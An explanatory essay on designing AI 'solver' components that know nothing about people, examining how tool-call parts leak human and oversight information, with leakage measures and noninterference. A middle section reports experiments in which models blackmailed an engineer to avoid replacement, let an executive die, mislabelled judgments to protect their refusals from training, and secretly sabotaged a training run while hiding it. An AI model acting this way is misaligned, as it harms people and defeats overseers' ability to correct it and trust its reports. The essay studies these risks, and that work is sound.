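# What tool calls reveal about people to AI components meant to know nothing of them

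## Why build an AI component that knows nothing about people?

Large AI models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they learn a lot about what people want, what persuades them, and how their companies and governments work. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have done a small amount of work on whether some systems should go without that knowledge. Such a system might design proteins or prove theorems without knowing who wants the result or why. The main attraction is that a system that can't predict people should find it hard to deceive them. In practice, though, people and other programs usually send an AI system tasks, documents and results, which may reveal information about people.

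### Components, tool calls and two kinds of knowledge

A component is one AI model or program inside a larger system, with its own inputs and outputs. Components cooperate through tool calls, each of which consists of a structured request from one component to another and the result that comes back. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page in the specification of a common standard for connecting models to outside software, describes tools as functions that a server offers and a language model can invoke, for instance to query a database or run a computation. A sample request on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) calls a tool named "search" with one argument, the word "otters". The server runs the search and returns what it finds. A pipeline is several components that pass work to one another to complete a task. For example, one model reads a customer's complaint, another writes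 a database query, and ordinary software runs the query.

A human model is anything in a system that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. It need not be a separate component. A language model trained on a million product reviews has a human model of sorts, spread through its weights.

Strategic knowledge is knowledge of people, institutions, goals and oversight that would help a system plan against or around them. It includes who can switch the system off, which committee approves its work and what that committee tends to overlook. Technical knowledge concerns how physical, biological, mathematical or software systems work. The two kinds overlap. The number of passengers who board a train at eight in the morning is an input to an engineering calculation and also a fact about how people live.

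### Why an audit is worth more when the system cannot aim at it

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), makes the fullest case for leaving human models out. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do across many fields, and it offers arguments but no experiments. Kumar and Garrabrant first distinguish what people want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to check whether they are getting it, such as approving a proposal after an hour's reading. A model that learns from approvals learns about the procedure. A system that aims for approval therefore drifts away from what people want wherever the two differ.

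Their example is designing a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers have built an AGI and are fairly confident, though not certain, that it is safe. They run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on fake city data, and then on more outlandish fake data to see whether it still works. It produces reasonable-looking designs, with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it designs.

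Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far engineers can trust a transit design that looks good to them depends heavily on whether the system that produced it models humans. If it does not, it cannot aim for the engineers' approval, and the design most likely looks good because it is good. If it does, the design may look good partly because the system plans transit well and partly because it models what transit planners find convincing. The engineers cannot easily tell these apart, because they have only their own judgement to assess the design with.

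Suppose, for illustration, that one design in five is good, and that judges approve 90 per cent of good designs and 10 per cent of bad ones. Out of a hundred designs they approve 18 good and 8 bad, so an approved design is good about 69 per cent of the time. Now suppose the system has a model of its judges that is accurate enough to make bad designs look good, so that 60 per cent of them are approved. The judges then approve 18 good designs and 48 bad ones, and an approved design is good only 27 per cent of the time. The judges' standards haven't changed, but the system looks more productive to them because they approve 66 designs instead of 26.

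Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. They compare the system to a student who prepares by studying past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse measure of what the student knows.

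A system built without human models can still end up producing flawed designs that people approve. When engineers reject a flawed design and debug the system until its designs look right, they are selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it a weaker pressure than the one a human model creates, since it acts only when someone audits and revises the system, whereas a system with a human model can search for approval during its ordinary work.

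The argument applies only where people judge the designs and where a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so insight into human taste won't help get a false proof accepted. Bridges and drugs fall in between, since engineers and regulators test them partly by measurement and partly by expert opinion.

### Manipulation needs a model of the person manipulated

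The other main argument is about bugs. A team with a sound theory of safe AI can still make a mistake in implementing it, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect the resulting misbehaviour to be more dangerous if it draws on knowledge of human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. This is far worse if the objective was to satisfy people than if it was to solve puzzles.

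The same reasoning applies to things a system might do that nobody asked for, such as breaking into secure systems, hiding its activity or manipulating its operators. All of these become much easier, they argue, with a good psychological model that predicts what mistakes people will make, what loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond. Hacking perhaps fits this argument only partly, since anyone who understands the code can find many software flaws without understanding the programmer. Manipulation is a clearer case because it consists of choosing words or actions for their effect on somebody, and a system that cannot predict that effect can achieve it only by chance.

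Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes an earlier version of the idea. The "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and its designers stop it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list of simple models allows. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists, who declined to discuss what goes on inside a person's head. The entry sketches two ways to build one. The AI could detect when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and switch to an approved model, or its builders could shape its abilities from the start so that it never becomes very good at modelling people.

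A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that this would make safety much easier. The commenter argues that if a system is under control only as long as it does not start thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. People who expect to get an AI's goals right have little use for an ignorant AI, but those who expect to get them slightly wrong may value the ignorance as a second line of defence. Kumar and Garrabrant write for the second group, which is why much of their case concerns mistakes.

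### STEM AI

The best-known concrete proposal of this kind is "STEM AI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. Developers also use transparency tools, which inspect what a model computes internally, to make sure that it is not modelling anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the motive and expects the resulting model to be much less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behaviour.

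Hubinger thinks a STEM AI would need safeguards beyond ignorance of people. The best possible STEM AI, optimised without limit, would in his view probably still have instrumental goals (aims that help with almost any task, such as holding on to resources) that put it at odds with humans. The sandbox does not guarantee safety either, because a model that considers only its technical problems could create further models that consider other things. He suggests either preventing the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal or making sure that any such search is "myopic", so that the model picks its output by some fixed standard and not by what the output will bring about. He hopes either remedy will be easier to enforce if the AI does not model humans, partly because a model that has to represent agents is more likely to become one.

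Hubinger weighs the narrow range of uses against the possible benefits of protein folding or nanotechnology, which he thinks could be worth more than anything else advanced AI offers. He also names a drawback specific to this proposal. A STEM AI cannot help align other AI systems with human wishes, because that work requires thinking about humans. It might therefore speed up technology, including tools for building more dangerous AI, without advancing safety research.

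In 2020, the obvious way to build such a model was to train it only on technical material. Developers now have more precise methods. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes one that filters training text by the token, which is a word or part of a word. But developers still usually train on large amounts of internet text. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that this seems ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation.

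### A hypothesis about catastrophe, and a design that follows from it

These proposals seem to rest on a more general hypothesis that an AI system could cause a catastrophe through its own planning only if it had both strategic and technical knowledge. A system with only technical knowledge might know how to make a pathogen but not that there are people to outwit or a world in which to gain power. If it had only strategic knowledge, it might know exactly whom to deceive but lack the technical means to do much with the opportunity. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly.

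Carlsmith comes close to distinguishing technical from strategic knowledge. He confines his analysis of AI takeover to systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, engineering, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. And they have strategic awareness, which requires a model good enough to answer questions like what would happen if they tried to stop humans from turning them off. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Carlsmith's categories do not exactly match technical and strategic knowledge, since he counts persuasion and political strategy among the advanced capabilities. But he says that a planning system skilled in one kind of research, and not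 in hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer.

Other writers give reasons to doubt that an AI needs both technical and strategic knowledge to be dangerous. The pseudonymous benwr (2025), in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, argues that nearly all the importance lies in strategic skill, above all the ability to predict individuals and groups. In benwr's example, an AI that cannot solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a person to solve it. If an AI can obtain technical skill this way, a component with only strategic knowledge may be dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, instead question the need for strategic knowledge, because an error with very large consequences need not involve any planning against human opposition. A human user with bad intentions can also supply the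 strategy that the system lacks.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists theory of mind (the ability to infer what people believe and why they act), situational awareness and persuasion among the capabilities that could help a system escape human control, but notes that there is no consensus on which combinations would be sufficient. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats autonomy as a necessary condition, and autonomy depends as much on what a system is allowed to do as on what it knows. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible in a narrow form, which is that removing strategic knowledge from a technically powerful component makes that component less likely to work against people deliberately. Accidents, misuse and the rest of the system would still pose risks.

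The hypothesis suggests a design with two components that communicate through tool calls. The planner knows the users and their aims and assigns the work. The solver does the technical work and, if the design succeeds, knows nothing about people. Suppose a health agency wants to get vaccines to villages without reliable electricity. The planner knows about the agency, its budget and the villages. It sends the solver a request for a container that weighs under 12 kilograms and keeps its contents between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius for four days in 40-degree heat. The solver returns materials, dimensions and a thermal calculation, which the planner turns into a proposal for the agency.

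This design goes beyond the earlier proposals. Hubinger's STEM AI is a single model. Kumar and Garrabrant want useful tasks turned into well-specified problems that do not depend on humans, and they reserve that job for humans or for systems that do not model humans. A planner that knows its users well breaks that rule. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay in favour of AI that stays under guaranteed human control, is closer to this design. It proposes composite systems in which no single component comes close to AGI and only the whole is both general and highly capable.

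Dividing a system into components guarantees little about how the whole behaves. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with separate modules. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another breaks the chosen plan into sub-tasks. No module has the goal of maximising the company's earnings within the law, yet together they form a system that plans strategically towards it. A planner and a solver could likewise form the dangerous combination in the hypothesis. But because the design separates the two kinds of knowledge, people or monitoring software can read what passes between the planner and the solver. Carlsmith similarly notes that humans can perform some of the sub-tasks in a modular system, including oversight, though he expects pressure for speed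 to push them out of these roles.

### The task itself carries traces of people

Keeping the solver ignorant of people requires limiting what it learns from requests at run time, as well as what it learns in training. Kumar and Garrabrant list this difficulty, under "Implicit Human Models", among the reasons their recommendation is hard to follow. They write that even seemingly independent tasks leak at least a little about their origins in human motivations. Their transit system is for human passengers, and it is hard to see how anyone could specify it without describing those passengers in some way. Even a more abstract task, such as a puzzle, contains information about its designer, especially if the designer has tuned it to encode a problem that people care about.

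Carlsmith adds that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from an innocuous source, even where no human could have anticipated the inference. The vaccine container example shows how few steps this can take. The request mentions no person, but 12 kilograms is a load one adult can carry, and vaccines are one of the few things that must be stored between 2 and 8 degrees. Kumar and Garrabrant were thinking of a task that someone sets once, with care, whereas a planner writes a new task with every tool call, each time because somebody wants something.

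## Which parts of a tool call carry information about people?

The request for a vaccine container was a single sentence, but most tool calls are longer, and almost any part of them can carry information about people. Suppose a planner that works for a city transport authority sends a solver a request to lay out bus lines for 12 stops. Besides this request, the solver may read standing instructions from its developer, attached documents, results from its own tool calls, and notes from earlier jobs.

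### What the solver receives, part by part

A solver can both receive and make tool calls. When the planner calls it, the solver is the tool and receives the arguments. When the solver calls another tool, for example to look up driving times, it reads that tool's description before the call and the result afterwards.

A tool's listing can carry information about people even if the tool is never called. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a program can request a list of a server's tools. Each entry has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. One of the specification's examples, "list_users", also has an output schema with fields for each user's name and email address. A solver that reads this entry can infer that the system has users and that somebody keeps a record of them. A transport authority's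 list might include "submit_to_committee" or "notify_press_office". Servers can show different lists to callers with different permissions, so a developer could hide such tools from the solver.

The solver also has a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which it reads before any request. If the developer writes "you design routes for the city transport authority, and planning staff review your work", the solver learns who it works for and who checks its output.

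Each request also carries metadata. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), every request in the July 2026 revision of the protocol includes the protocol version and the calling software's capabilities, and callers should identify themselves. The caller's name in the Model Context Protocol blog's sample request, "my-app", is uninformative, but a name like "mayors-office-assistant" would reveal more. The solver's developer can keep this metadata in the surrounding software, where the model never sees it.

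The arguments hold the task itself. Each one has a name and usually a type, which limits what it can express. A field that accepts only a whole number from 1 to 40 can carry little information about people, but a text field called "task" can hold anything. A language-model planner will probably fill the text field with prose, which may include reasons for the task.

Results can contain text, images, audio, links to files or whole files. Files also come with details beyond their contents. The specification's example of an embedded file includes its location, its intended audience and the date it was last changed. If the planner's list of stops came from a folder called "hmarsh/before-election", the file's location alone would reveal a surname and a political deadline to the solver.

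A tool can also reply that it needs more information. In the specification's example, a program requests the weather in New York, the weather tool requests the user's GitHub username, and the program repeats its call with the username included. If the solver is the tool, it can question the planner in this way, so what it learns depends on its questions as well as on what the planner chose to send.

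Error messages are either tool errors or protocol errors. Tool errors report problems that a model might fix, and the specification recommends passing them to the model. Its example rejects a departure date for being in the past and gives today's date, which a solver without a calendar would lack. A message such as "budget exceeds the limit set by the finance committee" would be just as helpful, but it would also reveal that a committee exists and can limit spending. Protocol errors report faults such as a badly formed request. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, describes these as errors that never reach the model, although the specification lets the calling software pass them on. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Telling a solver that someone has refused its call reveals something about oversight.

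The protocol stores nothing between calls. A tool that needs to continue earlier work returns a handle, such as "bsk_a1b2c3" for a shopping basket, and the caller sends it back next time. The specification advises making handles opaque, so that nobody can read anything from the characters. But a solver with stored records could use a handle to connect today's request with last month's. Some systems also give a model a written summary of its earlier work, which can repeat anything the model read.

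### A request for twelve bus stops

Here is an invented but realistic request from the transport authority's planner. Twelve stops make 132 ordered pairs, because passengers can travel from each stop to any of the other 11. The table counts trips between 7 and 8 a.m. on one school day.

```
Tool: design_bus_lines

Lay out bus lines for the 12 stops in the table. Give each line as an ordered list of stops, with the number of buses per hour.

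Budget: 9.6 million euros a year, at 100 euros per bus-hour.

We need the plan by 30 April. The transport committee votes on 6 May and the city election is on 20 May. If the vote is delayed, the next council will probably start from scratch.

The mayor's office has asked us to keep a direct bus from Riverside to City Hall. Helen Marsh in the planning department will check the total cost and make sure every stop has a bus.

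Attached: driving_times.csv, committee_minutes_11_March.pdf

Trips, 7 to 8 a.m., Tuesday 9 March (rows: from, columns: to)

                       CS  CH  MS  SH  UN  ES  HW  NF  MB  AE  RV  RP
CS Central Station      -  85  60  45  90  10  40   8   6   5   4  20
CH City Hall           12   -   8   5   6   1   2   2   2   1   2   3
MS Market Square       15  14   -   8  12   3   6   3   3   2   2   5
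SH St Anne's Hospital  18   3   6   -   4   1   1  14  12  22   3   2
UN University          10   4   9   5   -   1   2   3   2   2   2   4
ES Eastgate School      3   2   3   2   2   -   1   2   2   3   1   1
HW Harbour Works        9   1   4   1   1   0   -  11   7  19   0   2
NF Northfield         110  48  40  30  35  42  38   -   6   4   3  18
MB Millbrook           95  36  34  26  28  38  31   5   -   4   2  15
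AE Ashdown Estate      70  12  38  52  14  55  88   6   5   -   9  34
RV Riverside           44  31  12  14  16   2   3   1   1   0   -   4
RP Retail Park          6   2   4   2   3   1   2   4   3   6   1   -
```

The human-related content of this message falls into five kinds. Some of it is stated outright, and some a reader would have to infer.

| Kind of content | Stated | Only implied |
|---|---|---|
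| Facts about individuals | Helen Marsh works in the planning department and checks plans | Fifteen entries in the table are single trips, so each records one person's journey |
| Facts about institutions | A committee votes on the plan; an election follows two weeks later | The mayor's office can shape the plan without a vote; the next council may not want it |
| Goals | Lines within the budget; a direct bus from Riverside to City Hall | Somebody wants the plan approved before the election; Riverside matters to the mayor |
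| Facts about oversight | Marsh checks the cost and that every stop has a bus | Perhaps nobody checks the forecast travel times; there are six days between delivery and the vote |
| General regularities of human behaviour | How many people travel between each pair of stops | People leave home in the morning; some work nights; neighbourhoods differ in where their residents work |

The trip table contains no names of people, but it describes the city's inhabitants in some detail. About 62 per cent of trips start at Northfield, Millbrook, Ashdown Estate or Riverside, so these are probably residential areas. Of the passengers starting at Ashdown Estate, 23 per cent are going to Harbour Works and 3 per cent to City Hall, compared with 2 per cent and 24 per cent of those starting at Riverside. The largest group leaving the hospital is going to Ashdown Estate, which at that hour suggests staff going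 home from a night shift. Only two people travel from Riverside to Eastgate School, compared with 55 from Ashdown Estate, so Riverside's children may go to school elsewhere.

Combining the table with the text reveals more. Northfield sends 48 people to City Hall and Riverside only 31, yet the mayor's office asked about Riverside. Demand does not explain the request, but an election falls less than three weeks after the deadline, and a reader who knows about elections could use that to explain it. It is harder to say whether a solver without that background could do the same.

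The solver needs little of this to lay out the bus lines. It doesn't need Marsh, the committee, the election or the minutes. It needs the rule about Riverside and City Hall, but not the fact that the rule came from the mayor's office. Someone could also replace the stop names with numbers, though the trip counts would keep their pattern. The general regularities are hard to remove because they are the demand that the lines serve.

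Of the facts in this message, the solver least needs those about oversight, and they are probably the most dangerous to include. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a transit system that plans for its judges' approval, and the message gives the solver part of what it would need to do that. A design that meets the budget and reaches every stop will pass Marsh's check even if its travel times are made up.

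A planner will probably also send the solver comments on its drafts. A comment like "The committee won't accept a transfer at Market Square" is useful feedback, but it also describes what the committee approves. After twenty such comments, the solver has a rudimentary model of the people on the committee, even if it didn't get one in training.

### What models picked up from mailboxes and workspaces

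The planner chose every sentence of its request, but it may have attached the committee minutes without reading them. A solver that can search for documents itself could find far more information about people.

The best-known evidence on this comes from Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments, which tested 16 leading models in simulated workplaces. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 was placed inside a fictional company with access to internal emails. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

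The models used more than those two facts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reprints some of the reasoning from a version in which a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model. One model noted that Kyle's superiors had approved the wipe and given him full authority, that the security team had been briefed, and that a colleague who objected had already tried persuasion and failed. In the bus-line table's terms, the affair is a fact about an individual, Kyle's authority is a fact about an institution, and the security team's briefing is a fact about oversight. The affair gave the model something to threaten Kyle with, and the other facts helped it judge whether anything else would work.

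Researchers have also varied what the model is told. In one variant, the model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Nolan reported that most models cancelled it when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. They suspect that under another name the model partly loses the character its safety training gave it and reverts to behaving like AIs in stories.

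The cleanest test of a single fact comes from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They asked models to act as judges and label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers then varied one sentence about what would happen to the labels:

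- When the prompt explained that "non-compliant" examples would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls.
- When "compliant" examples would be used that way instead, it gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent.
- With no sentence about consequences, it gave the wrong label in 27.8 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 went from 74.4 per cent to 3.3 per cent when the consequence was reversed. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the difference came from knowing what the work was for. The bus-line message has several sentences about what the work is for.

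The effect was much weaker in models from other companies, which mislabelled about 1 to 14 per cent of calls under the first wording. Lynch and colleagues caution against reading this as a ranking, because they chose refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to care about, such as mass surveillance. In the version with no stated consequence, the judge was still told that it was working inside a training pipeline, so some clues remained. A stricter definition of the two labels cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model then declined to give a usable label.

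Another of their scenarios shows how a model can use facts about oversight. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in a fictional AI laboratory and objected to a planned training run. It learned from the team's chat messages that the project lead had overruled it and restricted its right to post. It reasoned that if it cancelled the run, she and the team would notice and restart it. It therefore replaced a data file with zeros, so that the run appeared to succeed but changed nothing. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs of the scenario and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In 12 of the 20, it remarked that the situation might be a test. Only one of the other 11 models interfered secretly, and it did so once.

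Stored memory played a part in a scenario where Claude Opus 4.5 came to believe that its company was misreporting a safety result. The model's notes from earlier work recorded that raising concerns internally had succeeded and that leadership had praised it. When internal efforts failed this time and the system blocked its emails to outsiders, the model considered its colleagues one by one. It judged that a junior researcher was "scared but possibly willing to act", then gave her the evidence and helped her word a public question.

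According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues add that Sonnet 4.5's failure rate got close to zero partly because it was trained on very similar scenarios, and that it still misbehaves in unfamiliar ones far more often than Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues mention another experiment in which Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test.

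The mailbox still contains the facts, so the improvement comes from how the models use them. One experimental model that had been through the new training listed blackmail as its first option, explained how it would work, and rejected it as a violation of its values. This is good news for people who deploy such models, but it helps designers who want to rely on the solver's ignorance less, because the facts reach the solver as easily as before.

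These results apply only partly to a restricted solver. They show that a model can collect facts about people and oversight from ordinary documents at run time and act on them within the same task. But every model tested had already learned in training what an affair is and why someone would want to hide one. The researchers also designed the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

### Traits that travel in numbers

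In all these cases, a careful reader could have found the sensitive facts in the text. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through outputs that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

The researchers start with two copies of one model. They give the first copy, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, through a system prompt or extra training. The teacher then performs an unrelated task, usually continuing a list of random numbers. A filter removes anything in the wrong format or with a visible link to the trait. The researchers train the second copy, the student, on what remains and ask it neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*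 that, in the number experiments, the filter removed between 23 and 38 per cent of the data and each student trained on 10,000 examples.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on publicly available models and extended it to people. One teacher's system prompt named Donald Trump as the object of its affection. A student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B trained only on that teacher's numbers and then named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers. The control student did so in about 0.06 per cent. The numbers themselves gave almost nothing away. A simple classifier trained to separate a teacher's sequences from control sequences scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

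Van der Weijden and colleagues also found that single-digit numbers carried the most of the trait and three-digit numbers the least. They had expected the reverse, because shorter numbers leave the teacher less room to encode anything. Limiting what a message can express therefore doesn't always reduce what a model can learn from it, at least over thousands of examples.

The trait can also persist through a chain of models. Vo and colleagues trained each model in a chain only on numbers generated by the previous one. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of its answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent, while the original model mentioned them in none of 300. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed a shift towards the trait, which a behavioural test without that prompt would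 have missed.

The effect has limits, some of which matter here. All these students learned the trait by training on the teacher's outputs, whereas a solver only reads a list of numbers at run time. That difference shrinks if developers later train the solver on logs of its conversations with the planner, which is a natural way to improve it. Training may not always be necessary, though. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) cites a paper by Weckbecker and colleagues on "subliminal prompting", in which misalignment spreads between agents that work together.

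In Cloud's experiments, a trait also passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a base model or behaved very similarly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A system prompt such as "you love owls" shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction. Training on the teacher's numbers produces nearly the same shift in the student, and a student built on the same model then also talks about owls. Another model represents owls differently, so the same numbers don't produce the trait in it. If that is right, a solver trained from scratch on filtered technical text would be fairly safe from its planner's traits, but one adapted from the planner's base model would not be. However, Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between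 different kinds of model.

Even under the right conditions, the effect is unreliable. Ministral-8B showed almost none of it in tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, and in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) a prompted preference passed on in only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on to a model instead of its original weights. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9 per cent with an empty one, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent.

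Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much each teacher's data raised the student's preference for 30 different answers. In 75.3 per cent of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, and it was usually a related one. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could push its student further towards green than towards emerald.

In all these experiments, models passed on dispositions, such as a favourite animal, colour or politician. The experiments did not test whether a student can pick up a fact, like the date of an election or the name of a reviewer. For the bus-line solver, the plain text of the planner's message is the larger source of leakage. Subliminal learning becomes a concern when developers use a planner's output as training data, because a filter that deletes every mention of people could still let through the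 planner's attitudes towards them.

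## What would it mean for no information to leak?

Deleting every name from the bus-line request would not hide what the trip counts reveal about the city's residents. A developer who wants the solver to learn nothing about people therefore needs a stricter standard than a list of forbidden words. Computer scientists have several, which they use mostly to protect secrets such as passwords and confidential files. All of them compare the message someone sent with the messages they might have sent. A message leaks something about a secret if a different secret would have made it more or less likely.

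### Measuring a leak in bits

The most general measure is mutual information, which Kumar and Garrabrant used in their argument about audits. To calculate it, let X be the secret, such as the identity of the solver's client, and let Y be the message that the solver reads. The mutual information between them is:

```
I(X;Y) = sum over all x and y of  p(x,y) × log2[ p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]
```

Here p(x,y) is the probability that the client is x and the message is y, while p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each on its own. If the client and the message are independent, p(x,y) always equals p(x) × p(y), so the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the sum is zero. The sum is positive in every other case.

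The same quantity can be written as H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain an observer is about the secret before reading the message, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left afterward. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose the solver's client is one of eight equally likely institutions. The entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one institution from eight. An observer who has read nothing will guess the client correctly one time in eight. The observer then reads a tool call and guesses correctly half the time. Min-entropy leakage, a measure based on guessing, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates:

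```
log2( (1/2) / (1/8) ) = log2(4) = 2 bits
```

The most that any call could leak about this client is 3 bits, which would let the observer guess correctly every time.

Min-entropy leakage depends only on how often the best single guess succeeds. Mutual information also depends on how many other possibilities remain, so the two measures can give different results for the same call.

| What the call reveals | Chance of guessing the client | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage |
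|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the client | 1 in 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The client is one of two institutions, equally likely | 1 in 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A hint at one institution, which is wrong half the time | 1 in 2 | 0.6 bits | 2 bits |
| The client's name | Certain | 3 bits | 3 bits |

An observer who follows the wrong hint in the third row still has seven institutions to choose from, which is why the mutual information is so low. If one correct guess is enough to do damage, min-entropy leakage is probably the better measure.

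Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when information has leaked. Suppose the client is either the city, with a probability of 80 per cent, or a property developer. Half of all calls raise the city's probability to 95 per cent, and the other half lower it to 65 per cent. The observer's best guess is the city either way, and it is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But each call changes what the observer believes, so the mutual information, which is zero only when nothing has leaked, is about 0.11 bits.

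The calls that lower the city's probability also make the observer less certain, raising its uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.93 bits. Gureckis (2021) discusses how learning something can make a person less certain in *A Note About Negative Information*. Mutual information is an average over all the calls that might have come, and that average can never be negative. A developer who finds that a single call would leave the solver less sure of its client therefore can't conclude that the call was harmless.

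Whatever the secret is, a message cannot leak more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of messages the sender could have chosen. A field that accepts only a whole number from 1 to 40 can leak at most 5.3 bits per call, but leaks can add up over repeated calls. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, so seven such calls could be enough in principle.

Both measures assume an observer who makes the best possible use of the message, so they can overstate what a real solver would learn. Suppose the planner labels each job by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to a long, random client number. The label depends entirely on the number, so their mutual information is high, but the solver can't work out the number from the label. If the planner used the client's name instead, a solver with a list of eight possible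 clients could compute all eight labels and find the match.

### Changing the secret and comparing the messages

Computer security has a related standard that needs no probabilities. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982 for computers shared by users who should not all see the same things. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. More formally, take any sequence of commands, delete those that came from the first group, and run the rest. The second group must see exactly the same output:

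```
output to group 2 after (all commands)
  = output to group 2 after (all commands except those from group 1)
```

A developer could adapt this into a test for a pipeline by running the planner twice on the same problem, changing only the facts that the solver should not learn. In the bus-line case, the developer might move the election from May to October and replace Helen Marsh with another reviewer. If the solver receives exactly the same request both times, those changes have not leaked. But a language-model planner may word its request differently each time anyway, so the developer would need to run each version many times and compare how often each wording appears.

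The developer must also decide which facts may affect the request. The trip counts must affect it, because the solver needs them to design lines for this city. The requirement for a direct bus from Riverside to City Hall is a harder case. The solver needs this rule too, but another mayor might have asked for a different one, so the rule reveals something about the mayor however the planner words it. If the mayor was equally likely to choose any of the 132 ordered pairs of stops, the rule reveals roughly 7 bits of information about that choice.

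Security engineers call a deliberate exception of this kind declassification. Even a login screen needs one, because rejecting a wrong password reveals that it was wrong. Noninterference only distinguishes between some influence and none, so engineers need a measure such as min-entropy leakage to judge how much an exception reveals.

### An AI that has the secret but cannot act on it

Noninterference limits what reaches the solver. A developer could instead let the secret reach the solver and limit what the solver does with it. A comment under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a 2021 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, recommends this approach for any design that is safe only while the AI doesn't know some fact. The comment describes an AI that simply forgets the fact, however much people tell it.

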